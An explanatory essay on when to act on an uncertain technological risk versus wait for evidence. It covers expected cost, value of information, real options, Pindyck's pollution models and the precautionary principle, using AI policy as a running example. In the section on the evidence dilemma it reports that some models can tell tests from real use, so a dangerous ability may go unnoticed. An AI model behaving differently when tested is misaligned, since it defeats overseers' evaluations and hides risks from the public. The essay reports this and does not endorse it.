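# Waiting for more evidence before acting on a technological risk: when it pays and what it costs on average

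## What it means to wait for more evidence

A government that suspects a new technology is dangerous, but isn't sure, has three options. It can intervene now, wait for more evidence and then decide, or commit to never intervening, whatever it later learns. A company with a product that may be unsafe and a household on a flood plain face the same choice. Regulators have faced it with pesticides, cigarettes, greenhouse gases and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, offers a way to compare the three options.

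Intervention means any costly step that prevents or reduces the harm, such as a restriction, a ban or a protective investment like a sea wall. Waiting differs from never intervening because a person who waits still plans to intervene if the evidence turns out badly. Waiting is useful only if the evidence could change the decision and comes while the harm is still avoidable. For example, a minister who would ban a product whatever its test results gains nothing by waiting for them.

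### Probabilities, costs and the two errors

The expected cost of a course of action is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability, so danger and expense can be compared on one scale. A 2 percent chance of a harm that costs 300 has an expected cost of 6, so an intervention that fully prevents the harm is worth making at a price of 4 but not at 10. In general, if intervention costs C and fully prevents a harm that would cost H, intervening now is better than never intervening whenever the probability of the harm is greater than C/H. Judging the third course, waiting, also requires knowing how soon the evidence and the harm are likely to come.

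The probability of danger changes as people learn. The prior is the probability they assign before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. Suppose the prior is 0.2, and a safety test raises a warning for 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 10 percent of harmless ones. After a warning, the posterior is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.67. If the test raises no warning, the posterior falls to about 0.05. How much it falls depends on how well the test distinguishes dangerous technologies from harmless ones. If the test raised a warning for only 10 percent of dangerous technologies, the same share as for harmless ones, the probability would stay at 0.2 after no warning.

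How long a risk takes to cause harm depends on its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A technology can be certainly dangerous and still do no damage for decades if the rate is low. When the rate is constant, the average time to the event is 1 divided by the rate, so a rate of 0.1 a year means an average wait of ten years. If ten years pass without the event, the average remaining wait is still ten years. Many real hazards have rates that change over time, because machines wear out and technologies grow more powerful.

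A step or a harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it later at reasonable cost. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, warns that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harms, though experts disagree on the probability. Spreading a technology can also be hard to undo. In the model of *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. Scaling up is risky because they cannot take the technology back, while waiting has a drawback because they want the benefits sooner. (Waiting in that model means delaying the technology, not delaying an intervention.) Laws and agencies can also outlive their usefulness, so irreversibility does not always favour early action.

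People who must decide before the facts are in can make two kinds of error. They can act against a harmless technology, which statisticians call a false positive or type I error, or fail to act against a dangerous one, a false negative or type II error. A chapter from the US National Academies describes an analyst named Page's version of this scheme for chemicals, in which a substance either causes cancer or does not, and each kind of misclassification has its own social cost. Without better evidence, reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other.

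Kaivanto (2025) uses this pair of errors to reconcile two principles from the debate over AI regulation. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. The innovation principle asks lawmakers to weigh what a rule would do to innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible because each requires regulators to take full account of the losses from both errors. The argument does not extend to strong forms. A rule against every step that carries some risk would also forbid inaction, since inaction carries risk too.

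### Waiting by calculation and waiting as a default

Two governments can both decide to do nothing for now, but for different reasons. One has estimated the danger, the costs and the likely timing, and found that waiting gives the better expected result. The other follows a rule against costly intervention until evidence of danger passes some threshold. Waiting as a default means applying that rule without first working out whether waiting is better in the case at hand.

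Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defers work on some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The plan argues that AI progress does not usually come in large jumps if inputs grow smoothly, and that safety research will speed up in parallel, so the company should foresee the deferred risks before they materialise. It also allows that the overall pace may accelerate, which would shorten the time available. These premises may be wrong, but an outsider can check each of them. For severe harms, however, the plan rejects a policy of "observe and mitigate".

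*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several statements that come close to the pure rule of waiting by default. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of advanced AI models, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In 1965, a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told the US Congress that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues warn against reading too much into quotations out of context. The warning is fair because a speaker may have done a calculation that the quoted sentence leaves out.

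Some of the statements call for stronger evidence when the policy is more committal. Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if policymakers pursue highly committal policy. A standard that rises with the cost of the intervention accounts for C, but it omits the size of the harm, H, and the timing.

Those who prefer a bar reply that the numbers do not exist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, hold that estimating the probability of risk from AGI is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. This is a serious objection to false precision but a weaker one to calculating at all, because the choice implies a probability even if nobody names one. A government that permanently rejects a fully effective intervention acts as if the chance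 of danger were below C/H. If it rejects the intervention only for now, it also acts as if the evidence will probably come in time.

A default is also weak because of how people produce evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that companies disclose selectively, that researchers study what is easy to measure, and that a system can work well until the day it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine flights before it exploded in 1986. In the safety test above, a dangerous technology might therefore raise no warning, so the absence of a warning should lower the probability of danger only a little, though none of these reasons shows that danger is likely.

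The length of the wait also depends on what counts as evidence. Bommasani and Singer's group count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and comparison with historical cases as evidence, alongside observed harm. They note that people could reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. A government that accepts such evidence may have enough to decide years before one that requires observed harm.

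### Doing nothing is also a decision

Many disputes about how much evidence to require before acting stem from a disagreement over whether inaction needs a justification. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good), argues that drastic measures against AI risk should meet the standard of rigorous, replicated science. A commenter objected that keeping to the status quo is also a decision with consequences. The commenter argued that if rigorous evidence is missing, the decision to do nothing lacks it too, so one should make the best choice that the available information allows.

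The author replied that this misdescribes the alternatives, which are acting on AI without good evidence and acting on another problem with good evidence. Money and attention are limited, so whatever is spent on a doubtful risk is taken from something else, often a cause with proven benefits. The European Environment Agency's review of false alarms gives an example. The American response to swine flu in 1976 drew resources away from other serious health risks and also led to some deaths. The National Academies chapter adds that erring on the side of caution protects people less if it has large opportunity costs or creates new risks.

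The commenter accepted that alternatives matter but denied that the better-evidenced one must be the better choice. If one stock will very likely return between 1 and 2 percent and another between 0 and 10, the first return is easier to predict, but its narrower range is little evidence about which is higher on average. Another remark in the thread gave a reason to favor better-evidenced options. People who pick the best-looking of many uncertain options tend to pick one whose merits they have overestimated, so they should discount shaky estimates heavily, perhaps by a factor of 100 where one cause is ten times less certain than another. That factor is a tentative rule of thumb for cases where the error in both estimates is large compared with the real differences between causes, and it is too harsh elsewhere.

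Both sides are partly right. Inaction is a decision, so it deserves no privileged position, but that does not make any particular intervention worthwhile. The reply that resources have better uses belongs in C, the cost of an intervention, which should include what the same money and attention would have achieved elsewhere. The estimate of danger should already be discounted for weak evidence. Once both adjustments are made, requiring extra proof before acting counts the same doubts twice.

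### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls the problem of acting too early or too late in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". It states that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions". A government that waits for proof, however, may leave its people exposed to serious harm in the meantime.

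They trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers knowing things about their systems that outsiders do not. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use, and some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. The dilemma is worse because the best systems improve from month to month, whereas major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Those years are part of the response lag, the time between deciding to intervene and the intervention taking effect, so they come on top of any time a government spends waiting for proof.

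The problem is older than AI. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, observed that nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. Bengio and colleagues describe mostly the same problem in a more severe form, because AI develops faster and there is less evidence.

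The dilemma is an incomplete guide to action because it describes the downside of each choice but not its size. A reader could cite it to support either an immediate ban or ten more years of study. This is hardly a criticism of Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, but a decision requires the missing quantities, including time, which people most often leave out.

### Short and long horizons

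The choice between acting on a risk and waiting for more evidence depends on how the time until harm might occur compares with the time until that evidence arrives. People commonly call a risk near or distant based only on the number of years until harm, which is little help in making this choice. Estimates of that number vary widely for AI. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts put the less-established severe risks decades away, while others believe society-wide harm could come within months.

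A short-horizon risk is one whose harm may arrive before conclusive evidence about it, or at about the same time. The time to harm divided by the time to evidence is then about 1 or less. A poison that takes 30 years to cause harm is a short-horizon risk if researchers need 40 years to establish that it is a poison. A fault that would bring down a bridge in two years is a long-horizon risk if an inspection can find it in a week.

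The same distinction applies in climate economics. In an exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a planner chooses between cutting emissions now and first learning how strongly the climate responds to them. Waiting can be best when the planner learns fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action becomes the better choice when learning is slow and the climate may tip quickly.

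### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Intervening costs 1 unit, say $1 billion. If the technology is dangerous, it will eventually cause harm that costs 50 units unless the government intervenes first. Conclusive evidence of the danger takes 4 years to appear on average. The example has two versions, which differ only in how soon the harm comes.

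| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology is dangerous | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost of intervening | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of the harm | 50 | 50 |
| Average time to conclusive evidence, if dangerous | 4 years | 4 years |
| Average time to harm, if dangerous | 2 years | 80 years |
| Time to harm divided by time to evidence | 0.5 | 20 |

The evidence and the harm arrive independently, each at a hazard rate that is constant over time. The evidence has a rate of 0.25 a year in both versions, while the harm has a rate of 0.5 a year in the short-horizon version and 0.0125 in the long-horizon one. Actual arrival times vary around their averages, so the evidence sometimes comes first even in the short-horizon version.

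Three simplifications keep the arithmetic manageable. First, there is no discounting, so a loss of 50 in the distant future counts as much as a loss of 50 today. Second, evidence appears only if the danger is real. A harmless technology therefore never causes a false alarm, but it is never proven safe either, and a government that waits sees either proof of danger or no evidence at all. Third, intervention works fully and at once, so a government that receives proof even a day before the harm can still intervene at a cost of 1 and avoid the loss of 50. This assumption favors waiting more than most real cases would.

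## When the chance to learn is a reason to wait

Waiting looks best when intervention is expensive and hard to undo, and good evidence is likely to arrive before the harm. In the worked example, a government that intervenes at once pays 1 unit for certain, but nine times out of ten the technology is harmless and the money achieves nothing. If the government were sure to learn in time whether the technology is harmful, it could wait, spend the money only if it is, and still prevent the harm.

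### What information is worth

The value of information is how much the expected result improves when people decide after learning something instead of before. In the example, a government that never intervenes faces an expected cost of 0.1 × 50, or 5. Intervening now costs 1, so it is the better choice on present knowledge. If the government could learn today, for free, whether the technology is dangerous, it would intervene only if the answer was yes, and its expected cost would fall to 0.1 × 1, or 0.1. Perfect information is therefore worth 1 − 0.1, or 0.9 units, which is $900 million.

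That is the most the government should pay for a perfect answer today. It is also the most the government can gain by waiting instead of intervening now, because the answer would come later, would usually be less reliable and would sometimes come too late to prevent the harm.

Information is worth most when the decision is close. In the example, the break-even probability, C/H, is 2 percent. At that probability, intervening and never intervening both have an expected cost of 1, and perfect information is worth 0.98. If the chance of danger were 50 percent, the information would be worth only 0.5, because the government would intervene anyway and be right half the time. At 0.1 percent, it would be worth about 0.05, because the government would leave the technology alone and almost always be right.

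Even a fairly good test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Suppose the government can run the safety test described earlier, which raises a warning for 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 10 percent of harmless ones. If the prior probability of danger is 10 percent, a result with no warning lowers it to about 2.4 percent. That is still above the 2 percent threshold for intervening, so the government should intervene whatever the result and gains nothing by waiting for the test. A better test, which caught 95 percent of dangerous technologies with the same rate of false warnings, would lower the probability to 0.6 percent if it raised no warning. The government could then reasonably leave the technology alone. Its expected cost would fall from 1 to 0.435, so this test would be worth 0.565. A government that wants to delay an intervention it would otherwise make should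 therefore be able to name a result that would lead it to cancel.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists took the idea from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. A real option is a similar right to take a practical step later, such as building a factory or passing a law.

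Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected net gain from building the factory now is $300. The expected gain from waiting a year and building only if the price rises is $386 in today's money, so being able to wait is worth $86.

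The factory passes the usual test, because its expected revenue exceeds its cost. Building it now is still a mistake, because the firm gives up the chance to avoid a bad investment. If the factory cost less than $642, however, the income lost by waiting a year would outweigh the value of that chance, and the firm should build at once.

Option value and the value of information are closely related. Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the right to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn by waiting. What they learn is valuable only because the decision is still open when the information arrives.

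### When waiting beats a policy that passes a cost-benefit test

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) applies this reasoning to pollution. A society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. The pollutant builds up, and 2 percent of the stock disappears naturally each year. Each ton in the stock now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years this will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability, and then stay the same. The society can permanently end its emissions by spending $2 billion, which it can't recover. It discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so $1 in ten years is worth about $0.67 today.

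Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares acting now with never acting. A ton of the pollutant does about $333 of damage over its lifetime in today's money, which is $20 a year divided by the sum of the decay and discount rates, 0.06. A year's emissions therefore do $100 million of damage, and ending them forever is worth $100 million divided by the discount rate of 0.04, or $2.5 billion. Subtracting the policy's $2 billion cost leaves a net benefit of $0.5 billion, so the policy passes.

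The society could instead wait ten years and then decide. If the damage proves high, ending emissions will then be worth $3.75 billion, a net benefit of $1.75 billion. If the damage proves low, ending emissions will be worth only $1.25 billion, which is less than the cost, so the society will let them continue. Waiting therefore gives an even chance of gaining $1.75 billion in ten years, which is worth $0.587 billion today, or $0.087 billion more than acting now.

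This margin is the gain from waiting minus the loss. Waiting lets the society avoid spending $2 billion on a benefit of $1.25 billion if the damage proves low, and the chance to avoid that mistake is worth about $0.25 billion today. But pollution continues during the ten-year wait, when the policy is, on average, worth having. That loss is about $0.165 billion, which is what it would cost to delay the policy by ten years and then adopt it regardless of the news.

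Both acting and waiting have effects that are hard to reverse. The money spent on the policy is a sunk cost, meaning society cannot get it back, which is a reason to wait. But the pollutant stays in the environment for decades, which is a reason to act. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, notes that ignoring sunk costs biases an analysis toward adopting a policy, while ignoring lasting damage biases it against adoption.

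Changing one assumption can easily reverse the result. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year instead of 2, each ton does damage for longer. The loss from waiting ten years doubles to about $0.33 billion, while the gain from being able to cancel the policy falls to about $0.17 billion, so acting now is better by $0.162 billion. The table shows this result and three other variations Pindyck worked out.

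| Version of the model | Better choice | Margin ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Wait ten years | 0.087 |
| Pollutant decays half as fast | Act now | 0.162 |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 a ton, not $10 or $30 | Wait ten years | 0.506 |
| Both of these changes | Wait ten years | 0.341 |
| Original numbers, but 90 percent of the policy's cost is recoverable | Act now | 0.098 |

### The good news principle

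Widening the range of possible damage from $10–30 to $0–40 makes waiting much more attractive, even though the bad outcome is worse. Pindyck explains this with a "good news principle". The society regrets acting early only if the damage proves low, because if the damage proves high, it ends its emissions under either plan. The value of waiting therefore depends on how much regret the society avoids in the good case, and that regret is greatest when the pollutant does no damage.

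A worse catastrophe can still be a reason to act now, because the principle assumes that the average stays the same as the range widens. Suppose the bad outcome worsens from $30 to $50 a ton and the good one stays at $10, so that present and average damage both rise to $30. In the same model, acting now is better than waiting by about $0.33 billion. Because the good outcome is no better than before, waiting avoids no more regret than it did, but each year of delay costs more.

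The principle also depends on the damage being gradual. While Pindyck's society waits, it suffers ten more years of pollution damage at the current, known rate, and the policy works just as well afterwards. But in the worked example, the full harm of 50 can arrive in any year, including the years of waiting, so the size of the bad outcome matters directly. Many environmental harms may be like this. In the 2006 paper, Pindyck describes damage that is barely noticeable until pollution passes an unknown threshold and then becomes severe. Such thresholds are a reason to intervene earlier and more strongly, although nobody has a general formula for how much.

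### How much extra benefit to require

With gradual damage, the case for waiting can be stronger than it appears from the narrow margin of $0.087 billion. Pindyck also solved a version in which society can adopt the policy at any time and the damage per ton fluctuates at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percent a year. At every pollution level considered, society should then adopt the policy only when its expected benefits are more than twice its cost. A government using the ordinary cost-benefit test would act as soon as the expected benefits exceeded the cost, which is much too early in this model.

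Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, extended the model to a planner who does not know whether the cost of pollution is rising or falling and has to infer the trend from experience. Larger random fluctuations lead the planner to act later on average, as in Pindyck's model. A steeper trend of unknown direction also makes the future more uncertain, but it leads the planner to act earlier. Greater uncertainty therefore does not always favor waiting.

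The best plan in this model is to act once confidence in a rising trend passes a threshold that rises over time. Waiting by default also involves a threshold for evidence, but Basei and colleagues derive theirs from the costs and the speed of learning.

Waiting is also less attractive when acting late costs more than acting early. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* includes a climate exercise in which a planner chooses how deeply to cut emissions, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. By waiting, the planner can fit the cut to the climate's true sensitivity, which is how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet. This gain is proportional to the variance that the new information removes. It disappears if late cuts cost more by a fraction equal to the removed variance divided by the square of the average sensitivity. For example,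 if the sensitivity is equally likely to be 2 or 4 degrees, the average is 3 and the variance is 1. An extra cost of one-ninth, about 11 percent, on late cuts would then cancel the benefit of even perfect information.

### Real options and early AI bills

Rinehart (2025) makes a real-options argument against early AI bills in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. Rinehart observes that regulators can use their authority now or hold it in reserve until they know more. A new rule gives up some of this flexibility, and a full assessment of the rule should count that loss. Rinehart concludes that when a new technology moves faster than the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

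Rinehart notes that AI is already subject to some regulation, counting more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level and pointing to existing powers over product recalls and consumer protection. Rinehart also accepts that waiting has a downside for companies, which want clear rules and less legal risk, but warns that badly designed state laws could leave everyone worse off.

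Regulators should count the flexibility that a new rule gives up. But Rinehart does not estimate the value of that flexibility, and it is not always worth keeping. In Pindyck's pollution model, changing the decay rate by one percentage point can reverse whether waiting is better. For AI, the answer depends on whether regulators could still act after waiting, whether they would learn more without acting, and whether laws are harder to reverse than harms.

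#### Whether the option survives

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal. A series of decisions is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a meaningful decision left to make. A call option on a share qualifies because the holder can lose no more than its price. A government that waits to act on a dangerous technology has no such limit on its losses, and in the worked example it could lose 50 units while trying to save 1.

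The right to act later can also become less useful. Collingridge observed that a technology becomes harder to change as people come to depend on it, and legislation itself takes years. Similarly, Pindyck argues in the 1990 paper that the less time a firm has to delay, and the more the delay costs, the less the irreversibility of an investment should affect its decision. For example, a firm whose patent is about to expire has little chance to invest later, so it gains little by keeping that option open.

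The existing powers that Rinehart lists help answer this objection. A regulator that can already order a recall can respond sooner because it does not have to wait for a new law. That helps when a harm builds up slowly or affects a few people first, but not when the harm is complete before anyone can order the recall. It is therefore hard to accept Rinehart's remark that "detection is more important than prevention" for existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity). People value early detection because it lets them prevent the harm, which they can do only if detection comes early enough and someone has the power to act on it.

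#### Whether information arrives by itself

In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) distinguish two ways of learning about the effects of developing a piece of land. Independent learning happens whether or not anyone develops the land, while dependent learning happens only if someone does. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest.

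For a new technology, these correspond roughly to learning by waiting and learning by doing. If people can discover a technology's faults only by using it, a ban would prevent that discovery as well as the harm. This supports Rinehart's advice to see where problems arise, at least when the early problems are small and fixable. Even then, if a small trial would reveal most of what there is to know, the need to learn does not justify unlimited release.

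Even independent learning is rarely free. Fisher and Hanemann stress that information usually costs money and appears only if someone takes steps to get it. A government that waits may therefore learn little, especially if companies have no duty to disclose the relevant facts they hold. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* draws the same distinction for a company deciding whether to adopt AI. Waiting preserves the company's flexibility but builds no capability, while a pilot project takes resources now and improves the later decision. A regulator's equivalent of a pilot may be a law that requires testing or disclosure. Such a law intervenes early, but it also produces the information that makes it worthwhile to wait on stricter measures.

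#### Whether laws are harder to reverse than harms

In Pindyck's original calculation, society cannot recover any of the $2 billion it spends on the policy. If it can recover 90 percent of that sum by reversing the policy after ten years, acting now is better than waiting by $0.098 billion. Acting and waiting break even when society can recover about 75 percent. Early action therefore also has option value if people can cancel it later. A society that can reverse its policy is in much the same position as one that waits and can act later, except that it suffers less damage in the meantime.

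Some laws impose costs that repealing them would not recover, such as the years companies lose when they redesign products to comply or abandon a line of research. Groups that benefit from a law may also fight its repeal. These are good reasons to count part of an AI law's cost as sunk. But the harms these laws are meant to prevent also differ in whether they can be remedied. If a hiring program rejects qualified applicants, a court can order the company to stop using it and compensate them, but no court can reverse a death. The real-options argument is therefore more convincing against a costly, permanent law on hiring software than against a temporary restriction on a system that could kill many people.

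### The irreversibility effect

The economists who first applied option value to the environment used it to argue for caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop natural land when the later benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. In both analyses, development is irreversible, so the chance to learn is a reason to leave the land alone for now.

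In a simple example, developing a valley brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the developed valley brings either a benefit of 60 or a loss of 40, with equal probability, for an average benefit of 10. Developing now is therefore worth 20 on average. Waiting until the second period to develop, without learning anything in the meantime, is worth only 10 on average, so a planner who expects to learn nothing should develop now.

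If the planner will learn the true outcome before the second period, preserving the valley becomes the better choice. The planner can then develop it only if the news is good, which is worth half of 60, or 30. The prospect of learning raises the value of preservation from 10 to 30, and economists call this increase of 20 the quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher themselves noted that developing now can still be better, even though it is irreversible. If the first-period benefit were 25 instead of 10, developing now would be worth 35.

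The irreversibility effect is the tendency for people who expect to learn more to choose a more flexible first step. That means delaying the development in the valley example and delaying the policy in Pindyck's original pollution example. When both the technology and the law would be hard to undo, we cannot tell from the effect alone which of them should wait.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. Many real choices, such as how much fuel to burn this year, are matters of degree, and their benefits are not proportional. Larry Epstein gave a condition for these cases in 1980, which Narain, Hanemann and Fisher restate in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002). It concerns how much a little more consumption today would add to, or take from, future welfare, which depends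 on what people will believe after the new information arrives. Better information makes those later beliefs more extreme, because people end up closer to certainty one way or the other. If the graph of this effect on welfare against belief is concave (bends downward), spreading out the beliefs lowers the average effect, so extra consumption today is less attractive and people should consume less. If the graph bends upward, they should consume more.

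Epstein's condition is mathematically useful, but working out which way the graph bends in a given case also requires knowing more about people's attitudes to risk.

### Whether expecting to learn justifies less precaution

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, compare two societies that consume a possibly toxic good. The toxin builds up over two periods, and its effects appear in the second. Both societies begin with the same beliefs about how harmful it is, but only one expects scientists to learn more before the second period. They ask which society should consume less in the first period.

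Expecting to learn more has two opposite effects on how much a society consumes now. Better knowledge will let it use the good more sensibly later, so it can expect to be better off, which makes it less worried about the future and more willing to consume now. But its later consumption will also vary with what the scientists find, which gives it a reason to consume less now, much as a worker with an uncertain income has a reason to save. Gollier and colleagues call these the wealth effect and the precautionary effect.

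The balance depends on two features of the utility function v, which represents how much people value each level of consumption.

- Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how strongly people dislike risk. It is high when the value of an extra dollar falls quickly as they become richer.
- Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly a risk to their future income makes them save more today.

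Gollier and colleagues prove that expecting to learn is a reason to consume less today, and so to prevent more, only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion (P > 2A). If prudence is less than that and the society can adjust its later consumption freely, expecting to learn is a reason to consume more now. The condition is exact when the harm has only two possible levels, when the risk is small, or when v belongs to a standard family of functions. Otherwise, expecting to learn can justify either more or less consumption today, depending on the risk.

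The condition is demanding under a common choice of utility function. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is proportional to x^(−γ), where x is consumption and γ is a positive number called relative risk aversion. Then A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x, so P is greater than 2A only if γ is less than 1. When γ is 1, doubling consumption halves the value people place on another dollar, and expected learning makes no difference to today's choice. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and expected learning calls for less prevention. The condition may well fail in practice. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe investments.

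They also add irreversibility by assuming that society cannot remove the toxin faster than it decays naturally. A society that expects to learn more then has another reason to consume less now, because it might receive bad news and wish it could undo its past consumption. When P is greater than 2A, the two reasons for caution reinforce each other. In one simulation with γ at 0.5, the toxin initially has an even chance of being highly damaging. If society expects news that will move this probability to either 70 or 30 percent, its best level of consumption today falls from 10 to 4, or to less than 2 with irreversibility. But when γ is 2, the two effects conflict, and the result depends on how much society expects to learn.

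Narain and colleagues think that this literature makes the irreversibility effect seem more fragile than it is. They argue that the condition on prudence guarantees the effect, but that the effect can still occur when the condition fails. The simulation with γ at 2 partly supports them, since a little more learning reduces consumption over part of the range once irreversibility matters. In the usual models, γ describes both people's aversion to risk and their reluctance to shift consumption between periods. When Narain and colleagues separated the two in simulations of a savings decision, the effect failed because of the reluctance to shift consumption, whatever the level of risk aversion. They consider this an unusual case, since analysts of investments normally add up discounted benefits over time. That makes the result less troubling for cost-benefit analysis, but it remains relevant to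 choices that affect a whole society's standard of living.

### What this means for the precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. It says that when there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify delaying cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This is weaker than many summaries suggest, because it does not require governments to prevent every possible harm and covers only cost-effective measures. It does cover serious damage that people could later repair. Gollier and colleagues misquote the phrase as "serious and irreversible", which would exclude such damage.

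The case for option value is compatible with this wording, because it does not treat uncertainty alone as a reason to postpone a measure. Waiting is worthwhile when people expect the uncertainty to shrink in time, the measure has costs that they cannot recover, and the damage done while waiting is smaller than the benefit of a better decision. A government can argue that a measure is not yet cost-effective if it has checked these conditions, but not if it has only observed that the science is unsettled.

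Gollier and colleagues test a stronger reading of the precautionary principle, that a society expecting to learn more should take more precautions today. They find that economic theory supports this reading only under restrictive conditions. Neither supporters nor opponents of the principle can assume that the prospect of better science always supports their position on early action.

The result also doesn't show how much prevention is right. It compares a society that expects to learn with an otherwise identical one that does not, and both may have good reason to prevent a great deal. If the best response without learning is to cut consumption by half, the best response with learning might be to cut it by 40 percent, which is less precaution but still a large cut.

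The principle may also have justifications unrelated to learning. Gollier and colleagues suggest that it could protect the public from decision makers who take advantage of knowing more than others and being hard to monitor. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, add that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global, even if they would be efficient. A government could therefore have good reason to commit to early action, even where an ideal planner with the same information would sometimes wait.

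## When the harm comes before the evidence

Pindyck's society knew that its evidence would arrive in ten years. In the worked example, both the evidence and the harm can come in any year, so the result of waiting depends mainly on which comes first.

### The in-time probability

The in-time probability, q, is the chance that conclusive evidence comes before the harm if the technology is dangerous. Suppose that evidence arrives at a constant rate λ, the harm arrives at a constant rate h, and neither affects the other. The chance that neither has arrived by time t is e^(−(λ+h)t). For the evidence to come first at time t, both must have held off until then, and the evidence must arrive in the next short interval, dt, which has a chance of λ dt. Adding up these chances over all future times gives

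q = ∫₀^∞ λ e^(−(λ+h)t) dt = λ / (λ + h).

In the short-horizon version of the example, the evidence has a rate of 0.25 a year and the harm has a rate of 0.5, so q is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. In the long-horizon version, the harm has a rate of only 0.0125 a year, so q is 0.25/0.2625, or 20/21 (about 95 percent).

The chance q that the evidence arrives before the harm depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If R is the average time to harm divided by the average time to evidence, then q = R/(1 + R), so the chances are even when R is 1. The government in the short-horizon version could raise q from 1/3 to 1/2 by doubling the speed of research or halving the rate at which the harm arrives. To raise q to 90 percent through research alone, it would have to make the research 18 times faster.

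The formula assumes that evidence can arrive at any time. If it comes from a study that takes exactly four years, it arrives in time only if the harm does not occur during those four years, and q in the short-horizon version falls to e^(−2), or 14 percent. The average time to evidence is still four years, but evidence that arrives at random times sometimes comes early, when it is more likely to precede the harm. In the long-horizon version, q is about 95 percent either way.

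Independence is also a simplification. A failing bridge may creak before it falls, and small accidents with a machine may warn of a large one. In such cases, evidence tends to appear as the harm approaches, so q is higher than the formula gives. Other dangers give no clear sign until the harm occurs.

### Harms without warning signs

If nothing detectable precedes the harm, λ and q are both zero, and better monitoring does not help.

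*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes this case for AI agents that take consequential actions in the financial system. It assumes that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action before it takes effect. No policy of monitoring and intervening while the agents run then changes the chance of an eventual catastrophe. That chance depends only on the hazard rate of the irreversible event, which people can lower only in advance, for example by removing a dangerous capability or by making fewer firms depend on the same underlying model.

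This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that q is zero, so in practice it matters whether anyone could intercept the action. For instance, a delay on large payments would give a reviewer time to cancel one, and q would no longer be zero.

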